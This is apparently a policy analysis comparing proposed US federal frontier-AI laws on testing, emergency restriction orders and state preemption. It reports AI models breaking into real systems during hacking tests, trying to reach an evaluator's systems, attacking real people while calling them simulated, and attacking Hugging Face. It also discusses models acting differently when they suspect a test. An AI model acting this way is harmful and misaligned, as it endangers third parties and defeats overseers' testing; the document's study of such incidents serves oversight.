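Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set minimum safety standards and enforce them. It cites the ban in the original RAISE Act as a way to act against companies that fail to protect the public. A shared minimum would remove the advantage a company gains from a lax framework. The EU has only partly achieved this, because two signatories of its Code can set different limits for equally capable models. The Commission could correct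 this by applying one standard to both, but only if it used its powers consistently.

Transparency can still help companies maintain restraint, because a published report gives them better evidence of a rival's tests and safeguards, even if it arrives only on the day of release.

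## How a model would be judged too dangerous to release

A law can restrict equally dangerous models equally only if someone measures each model's danger in the same way. The state laws and the European Code of Practice leave most of this measurement to the developers. The federal proposals of 2026 would bring in outside evaluators, but they differ on who the evaluators should be and what level of danger is too high.

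### What the tests would cover

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes four dangers listed in the company's June framework. Developers would test whether a model makes it much easier to create a biological weapon, whether it can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, and whether it might act outside their control. They would also test how far it can automate AI research, which could make the other three dangers worse. At least one independent evaluator would then publish a review of the results. The FRONTIER Act covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention automated AI research.

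OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, with a similar list of dangers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line analysis of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, found no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There were no agreed methods even for hacking or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term. Defining a reportable "critical safety incident" could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

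OpenAI wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to develop the missing methods with the developers. Officials need the developers' expertise, but Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous, and recommends that the government publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests tracking automated research with figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of a developer's computing that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of the output that a human examines. These figures would show how fast automation is growing, but not at what point it becomes dangerous.

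For now, each developer sets its own danger thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may reflect better science, but they make it harder to compare one developer's models with another's.

### Who would do the testing

| Proposal | Who tests | How the tester qualifies | What a bad result leads to |
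|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A private verifier that the developer hires | Commerce Department licence | Recommended repairs, or referral to the commerce secretary if the danger is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A private evaluator | Certifies itself | The Commerce Department may make its own case in court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Government office | Recommended repairs and published findings |
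| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | An outside team inside the company | The company's invitation, for now | Reports on incidents and broken commitments |

#### Licensed verifiers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a private organisation that wants a licence to verify AI models would have to submit its testing methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. An under secretary of commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

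Only very large developers would have to hire a verifier, so Birch, the invented lab with no revenue, would not need one. The verifier would see unredacted records, have access to staff and systems, and assess internal use as well as public releases. The developer could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access.

The verifier must send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier has another 7 days to judge them. The public gets a redacted version of the report within 30 days. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

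Reports are due at least every six months, regardless of when the developer releases a model. A developer could therefore launch a new model between reports, before its verifier has assessed it. The verifier can report more often, and the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill does not require the developer to wait for either before launching. Developers would also not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the under secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client.

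#### Evaluators that certify themselves

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, also requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). This restriction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June framework, which asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

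Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious government. After the export controls, Anthropic had reason to fear officials with the power to decide what counts as safe. But without a common standard, two evaluators could both comply with the law and still reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. After criticism of the draft, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, suggested that future proposals would address some of its problems.

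#### Government testers

CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements. The June federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. OpenAI's blueprint goes further by requiring the most capable models to undergo CAISI's tests before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

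If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the testers were most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. CAISI would probably find it harder to hire experts than to pay for computers, because the experts it needs can earn far more at the companies it tests. Many of its recruits would come from those companies, so it would need rules against conflicts of interest.

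Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons, and they don't depend on developers for business. But they answer to politicians, so their independence from developers doesn't guarantee that they will treat all developers equally. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed the export controls on Anthropic without publishing its criteria.

#### Evaluators inside the company

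In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, giving METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Evaluators who visit only before a launch can't easily do this work.

METR had received some material from Anthropic before that commitment. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about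 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

So even preparing to share records with outsiders helped uncover a problem. However, Anthropic's own staff found the incident, and sharing transcripts gives outsiders much less access than Amodei promised. He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators.

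### How much danger is too much

The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier has to consider the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the probability of disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 3% would calculate a loss of $30 billion and fail it. Current tests probably can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened.

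The standard can also treat equally dangerous models differently. If a rival's model carries the same 1% risk but is expected to bring only $5 billion in benefits, it fails because the expected loss is twice the expected benefit. The standard can therefore allow a popular product to carry more risk than an unpopular one, which would favour companies that already have many customers. The under secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to limit such differences, for example by specifying how verifiers estimate benefits.

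### Shopping for the easiest auditor

When developers choose and pay their evaluators, a strict evaluator may lose clients to a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The pressure would be strong because there are only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one could lose a fifth of its potential business.

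A licence limits this competition by setting a minimum standard. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate in practice. This is a good reason not to fix one testing method in law. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anyone noticed.

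The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers, since one disaster could bankrupt a small testing firm, but it removes a reason for them to be careful. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners do the same work, and would withdraw it once the public depends on private verifiers.

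The bill forbids fees that depend on the result of the yearly audit, in which an outsider checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed verifiers to the under secretary. ARI proposes more specific remedies. Developers would pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and examiners would rotate. A strict cap would be hard to meet at first, because a verifier with five equal clients and no other business earns 20% of its revenue from each. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

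ARI would also introduce private verifiers gradually. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Later, each developer would choose one private verifier for each type of risk, and the government would examine the same risk separately. In the last phase, a second private verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's work. If two results differed markedly, they would be reviewed. This addresses auditor shopping more directly than a ban on result-based fees, because a developer gains little from hiring a lenient verifier if a second examiner is likely to expose it.

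Khan questions whether a private market is needed. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, but with about five developers, the number may be manageable. Government testing could also start sooner and would avoid having companies pay their own assessors. But testing more new versions and internal models could eventually require outside help.

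### One hacking test for rival models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has given competing developers' models the same hacking test, The Last Ones, which is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI says each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The April version of Mythos Preview had stood out for the same score.

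Ten attempts give only a rough measure of a model's reliability. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would score exactly 3 out of 10 in about 13% of such tests, and a model that succeeds half the time would do so in about 12%. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in reliability. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but its lead over GPT-5.5 could be partly luck. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get at least 6 of the 9 successes in their 20 combined attempts about 18% of the time. Its success on the institute's second simulation is further evidence that it is stronger.

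A legal test would need more attempts and fixed conditions. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. It allows only 2.5 million on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, and accepts that this understates what new models can do. If developers could choose their own limit, they could make a model look less dangerous by allowing it fewer tokens.

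The shorter tasks are also becoming too easy. The institute has six that it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after the institute removed the token limit. When two models score close to 100%, the test can't show which is more dangerous.

In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models have since exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, task length grows by a factor of about 2.4 in the six months between two reports under the FRONTIER Act, so a fixed test could soon be out of date.

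### When scores are equal but safeguards differ

Evaluators usually run hacking tests without the public product's safeguards. The score therefore shows roughly what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting past every filter, but not how risky a general release would be.

Suppose 1,000 criminals try to misuse each of two equally capable models. If one developer's safeguards stop 99% of them and the other's stop 90%, 10 criminals succeed with the first model and 100 with the second. With an open-weight model, nearly all 1,000 might succeed, because they could remove the safeguards.

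Two models with the same hacking score should therefore carry the same duties, but their developers need not be allowed to offer them equally widely. A rule could use the hacking score to decide which models it covers, and a separate test of the safeguards to decide how widely each developer may offer its model. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-5.5 if its filters had passed the test. Anthropic, whose safeguards were not yet ready, would have had to keep Mythos Preview restricted. Both developers would have needed equally strong protection against theft, because someone who steals a model can run it without the filters.

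Comparing safeguards fairly is difficult too. Finding no universal jailbreak in 50 hours of testing would be much weaker evidence than finding none in the more than 1,000 hours spent on Fable 5. A safeguard's success rate can also drop suddenly, from stopping 99% of attackers to stopping very few, once someone publishes a reliable way around it.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests for loss of control are meant to show how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This figure does not show how often the model believed it was being tested, or whether it behaved better as a result.

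Anthropic's own audit looked for an effect of test awareness on the model's choices. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that internal signs of this awareness were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an evaluator cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

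Test awareness matters less when a model succeeds at something dangerous, because completing a 32-step attack shows that the model can do it, whether or not it recognized the test. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may be holding back. Even successes need checking, since models sometimes cheat. AISI describes a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

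Bad behaviour can be real evidence even when a model reasons that its victims are not real. During a test in July, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

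The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests in response to the July incident. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If CAISI had to pause testing in the same way under OpenAI's blueprint, developers could release their models untested as soon as the deadline passed.

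## How a government could block or limit a model

To stop a developer from releasing a model despite a bad test result, someone needs the power to issue a restriction order, a legally binding order that blocks, suspends or limits a model's release or use. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had to rely on export-control law for that power. Since then, members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed powers designed for AI models. The proposals differ mainly in who decides, how much the government must prove, and whether customers can use the model during a dispute.

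An invented case helps to compare them. Atlas, the company with $20 billion in annual revenue from the earlier examples, plans to put a new model on general sale in ten days. An independent evaluator has the model attack a simulated electricity network. In 4 of 10 attempts, the model takes over the control systems and cuts off a whole region, so it could make attacks on real power grids much easier. The evaluator estimates that such a blackout would cause $5 billion in property damage. The evaluator has also found a way past Atlas's filters. Nobody knows of a group planning an attack. Atlas thinks its filters are good enough and wants to release the model on schedule.

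Under current laws, no official in California, New York or Illinois can block a model for being too dangerous, and the European Commission can demand restrictions only once the model is on the EU market. The US commerce secretary could try export controls again, but they might not survive a court challenge.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The power to suspend a model partly fills a gap that Bullock had pointed out in the Great American AI Act, the June draft behind the bill. Under that draft, a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might not have had to act on the auditor's findings.

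The commerce secretary makes the decision. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, a new official, but does not need that official's agreement. An order can cover a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

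- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order and state the facts and reasons in a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the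 facts at that time.

If the evaluator in the Atlas case is a licensed verifier, the bill's deadlines could produce this sequence:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The 72-hour deadline for telling the secretary, who issues a provisional order the same day without notice |
| 10 | Atlas's planned release date, which the order blocks |
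| 13 | Last day for Atlas to request an expedited hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the secretary's decision, if Atlas waited until day 13 |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| 137 | A final order issued on day 47 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary would have to show that the model could contribute to a $5 billion blackout by giving attackers help they can't get publicly. Atlas might reply, as Anthropic did about GPT-5.5 in June, that a rival's public model already gives the same help. The bill is unclear on whether that defence would work. It covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", which seems to favour Atlas. But it excludes information only if the public can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's model does not count. If courts accepted Atlas's reading, the sale of one dangerous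 model could keep the government from restricting any later model with the same ability.

An order can be much narrower than a ban. The secretary can limit the order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or make it depend on specified safeguards. Atlas might have to keep the model off general sale but be free to let power companies use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Atlas couldn't avoid the order by releasing a copy under another name.

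Each order must state the conditions for ending it. The secretary must lift the order once Atlas meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer an application to lift it. In June, Anthropic had no such published conditions to meet.

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. In the worked example of two rival firms, where one unit was worth $100 million, an expected penalty of $400 million made restraint worthwhile whatever the rival did. A public release is easy to detect, so the accumulated penalties could reach that amount after 40 days. But Atlas takes in an average of about $55 million a day and could afford to keep paying for some time. A company of this size is probably deterred more by the criminal penalties, under which a person who wilfully violates an order can get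 up to ten years in prison.

#### Hearings and courts

At the expedited hearing, the Commerce Department must give Atlas all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The government therefore bears the burden of proof, but the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, decides whether the government has met it.

Atlas can then take a final order to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge may overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Atlas therefore has to show that the secretary acted unreasonably or illegally, and the judge does not decide afresh how dangerous the model is. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

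Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, Atlas might never get ordinary court review. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time when companies replace their models every few months.

#### Who would alert the secretary

Only the licensed verifiers of very large developers must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. If Birch, the hypothetical lab with no revenue and no verifier, had built the grid-attacking model, officials might not find out in time, because a dangerous test result does not automatically count as an incident that Birch must report. The bill does not require the secretary to act, even after a verifier's warning.

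The under secretary's office would also have a lot of other work. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists its duties, including writing regulations, licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the Commerce Department has published relevant methods. If an understaffed office never published any, the secretary could make the finding without an assessment.

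Bullock also had doubts about the June draft because Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought it worth creating the legal mechanisms for a time when officials took the danger more seriously.

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. In August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted rules on keeping models contained, after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives record still listed the bill as pending in committee in early September. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none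 had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October, sets a similar threshold of danger but leaves the decision to a judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and the suspension could cover internal use.

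In the Atlas case, the evaluator would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report to the Commerce Department. According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own detailed case in court rather than just pass on the evaluator's report, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Atlas could legally release the model on day 10 unless the judge had ruled by then. A judge who treated the case as an emergency might rule in time, but only if the department had its evidence ready within days.

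Public accounts of the draft describe no fixed time limit for a suspension and no special penalties. Under ordinary federal procedure, the judge decides how long an injunction lasts and can punish disobedience as contempt of court, and the losing side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone uses Atlas's model to cause the $5 billion blackout in the next three months, an expected loss of $100 million. If a three-month suspension cost Atlas $300 million in sales, a judge who compared the two figures could refuse to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act does not require this comparison for an emergency order. The secretary only has to find that the catastrophic risk is present or impending.

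Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The drafting is lopsided, but the omission may matter less than it seems to, because the Commerce Department has to prove the danger anyway. A judge would therefore hear about the blackout before considering the harm to Atlas.

#### Whether the draft makes a model harder to stop

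Calvin also argued that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same complaint from AI safety advocates. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two models within hours by sending a letter. According to Politico, the draft would bar any federal "department, agency, or officer" other than Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would have to go to a judge. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

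Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. If he is right, the critics are wrong about federal power, and Commerce could treat Atlas as it treated Anthropic in June. But the draft would then give Anthropic much less protection from another letter like June's. If the ban on other suspensions covers export controls, the draft would remove the only binding tool the federal government has used against a frontier model.

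On balance, the critics have the better argument about speed and the states. Their argument about federal power is weaker, because current law does not clearly allow the government to stop an American company from selling a model to Americans. The draft would create that power, though it would be hard to use.

Cimino defended the judge's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the plan to how courts handle urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. He also accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace-safety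 law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thinks the government should take a dangerous model down at once and argue afterwards.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that the evaluator, which the developer chooses, may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This is a serious problem because the Commerce Department would have to make a case separate from the evaluator's, possibly without comparable access to the model.

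The draft has some advantages. Hashim thinks it is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, and it deals with failures to contain a model and with the risks of automated AI research. When the draft leaked, no member of Congress was known to have introduced it. After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the text on state laws and said it was open to discussing the blocking power and the danger thresholds further.

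### The Senate talks

Three senators have been negotiating another version: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. No text had appeared by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks. Under this version, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government.

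The bill would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take precautions against harm to others. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Atlas might break this duty by ignoring the hole in its filters, even if no attack was imminent. But people usually enforce a duty of care by suing after harm has occurred, so the duty alone might not stop the release.

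The government would probably need its blocking authority to stop Atlas in time, but that authority might not cover threats to power grids. Cruz wrote that he was working with the other two senators on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those risks would not cover a model that attacks power grids.

The senators also disagreed about testing. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. According to Bot Mutiny, Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models, and their objections were slowing the talks in October. Cruz had cancelled a markup before the August recess, but said in September that his committee might hold one.

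### Licensing

A licensing system would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, while an emergency power would let them release it unless the government stops them. In a policy brief, the campaign group ControlAI has called for a licensing system.

In the Atlas case, Atlas would have to show a licensing agency that the model was safe enough, and the agency could refuse a license until Atlas had repaired its filters. The agency would not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The model would stay off the market if the agency was slow or uncertain, whereas under an emergency power it would usually stay on sale if the government was uncertain.

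| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Federal judge | Government, details unsettled | Licensing agency |
| Standard | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Model judged unsafe | Model safe enough to approve |
| Who must prove it | Commerce, at its own hearing | Commerce, in court | Unsettled | Developer |
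| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | No fixed limit reported | Unsettled | Until approval |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Unsettled | Depends on the law |
| Can Atlas release during a dispute? | No, once an order is in force | Yes, until a judge rules | Unsettled | No |
| State law | Displaces disclosure, audit and incident rules | Displaces similar rules and bars state suspensions | Would override state AI laws | Depends on the law |

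Licensing delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a review delays each release by two months, which costs the public and the developer $400 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that a dangerous model would do $20 billion in damage before an emergency order stopped it, and that a licensing agency would catch every such model. Licensing would then be worth the delay if more than 2% of new models were that dangerous, because 2% of $20 billion is $400 million. If verifiers and emergency orders already stopped half of the dangerous models before release, the break-even share would rise to 4%.

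The case for licensing depends on how often frontier models are dangerous and how well the emergency system works. Supporters can argue that neither is known and that one mistake could do enormous harm. Opponents can argue that an agency with too few experts would delay dozens of harmless models and still approve a dangerous one.

A law can also combine the two approaches. The model bill that Zvi reviewed in *RTFB* would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, a permanent regulator that could also use emergency powers. A regulator might need such powers even after approving a model, if someone later found a way around the model's safeguards.

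### Whether "imminent" comes too late

In everyday speech, an imminent attack is one that is about to happen. If courts read the bills this way, the government could not block Atlas's model until someone was about to use it to attack a power grid, and officials would rarely learn of such a plan in time.

The FRONTIER Act's wording allows a broader reading. The catastrophic risk must be "present or impending", and the bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance of serious harm. On this reading, the risk from Atlas's model becomes impending when a release is ten days away and the filters don't work, even if nobody has planned an attack. The secretary could intervene even earlier, because orders can also cover development and internal use.

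The broader reading fits the text well, but it makes "imminent" mean very little. A judge might doubt that Congress meant the word to add so little, and a cautious secretary might wait for stronger evidence to avoid losing in court. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a model with a dangerous ability and inadequate safeguards qualifies even if no attack is known. Cimino described almost exactly this aim when he said that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", but his company's draft also requires an imminent risk.

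To issue an order under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must also find a risk of widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the harm need not have happened yet. Politico noted that none of the incidents reported over the summer, in which AI agents hacked or probed websites, appeared to have caused harm on that scale. Officials would have to argue that a model that broke into one company's computers could also do so. That argument might fail for a model that repeatedly caused $100 million in damage, because each incident counts separately.

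Mowshowitz wrote that the thresholds had always been a compromise and that the attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for lowering them. Cimino replied to critics of Anthropic's draft that its threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate that threshold. A lower threshold would let the government act on less serious warnings but also give it more occasions to interfere with ordinary products.

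### Protection from arbitrary orders

The June export controls gave companies good reason to fear an open-ended power to block models. Politico traced the decision to a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the lack of a transparent process. Even if officials never use such a power, the threat of it may be enough to make a company agree to unrelated demands.

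The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and sets time limits. It also has a clause that makes Section 8 the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause applies to every federal official, including the president, and lets a developer sue over an order issued in any other way. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might also cover informal pressure such as the reported request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6.

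This protection applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited possible intelligence uses by an adversary's military. A future secretary could give that reason again and argue that Section 8 did not apply because the order concerned foreign access to technology. A court would then have to determine the government's real motive, which might take longer than the restriction lasts.

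Anthropic's draft gives developers stronger protection against arbitrary orders, because the secretary would have to persuade a judge before restricting a model. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic had put its own protection ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz would let the government act first and give the developer a quick challenge in court, which would also protect against arbitrary orders. The FRONTIER Act is close to this, but ordinary court review may come more than six weeks after the order. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the model stays blocked.

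Neither bill fully solves the competitive problem that common rules are supposed to solve. An order under the FRONTIER Act names one developer. If a rival had an equally dangerous model, the secretary could restrict Atlas and leave the rival alone, and Atlas would lose business just as a firm that restricts its model voluntarily does. The bill improves on the June export controls because the same legal standard applies to both companies and the secretary must publish final orders, with redactions for secrets. Atlas could point to the unrestricted rival in court, where judges often regard unexplained differences between similar cases as a sign of arbitrary action. But the court might then lift Atlas's order, which would leave two dangerous models on the market.

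### Preemption of state laws

All three federal proposals would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

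The bill's sponsors had narrowed this part considerably. The June draft would have displaced, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but he opposed it because he feared that courts would apply that phrase well beyond the state safety laws. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act is close to this exchange, but it would displace state rules without a three-year limit.

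The new wording leaves some room for states to block a model. They could not require official approval before a release, because the bill counts such a requirement as part of the audit area. But a plain ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one New York dropped, does not clearly belong to any of the three areas, and Section 8 is the exclusive route only for federal officials. New York might therefore be able to bring the ban back and ask a court to enforce it against Atlas, although Atlas would certainly argue that federal law preempts it.

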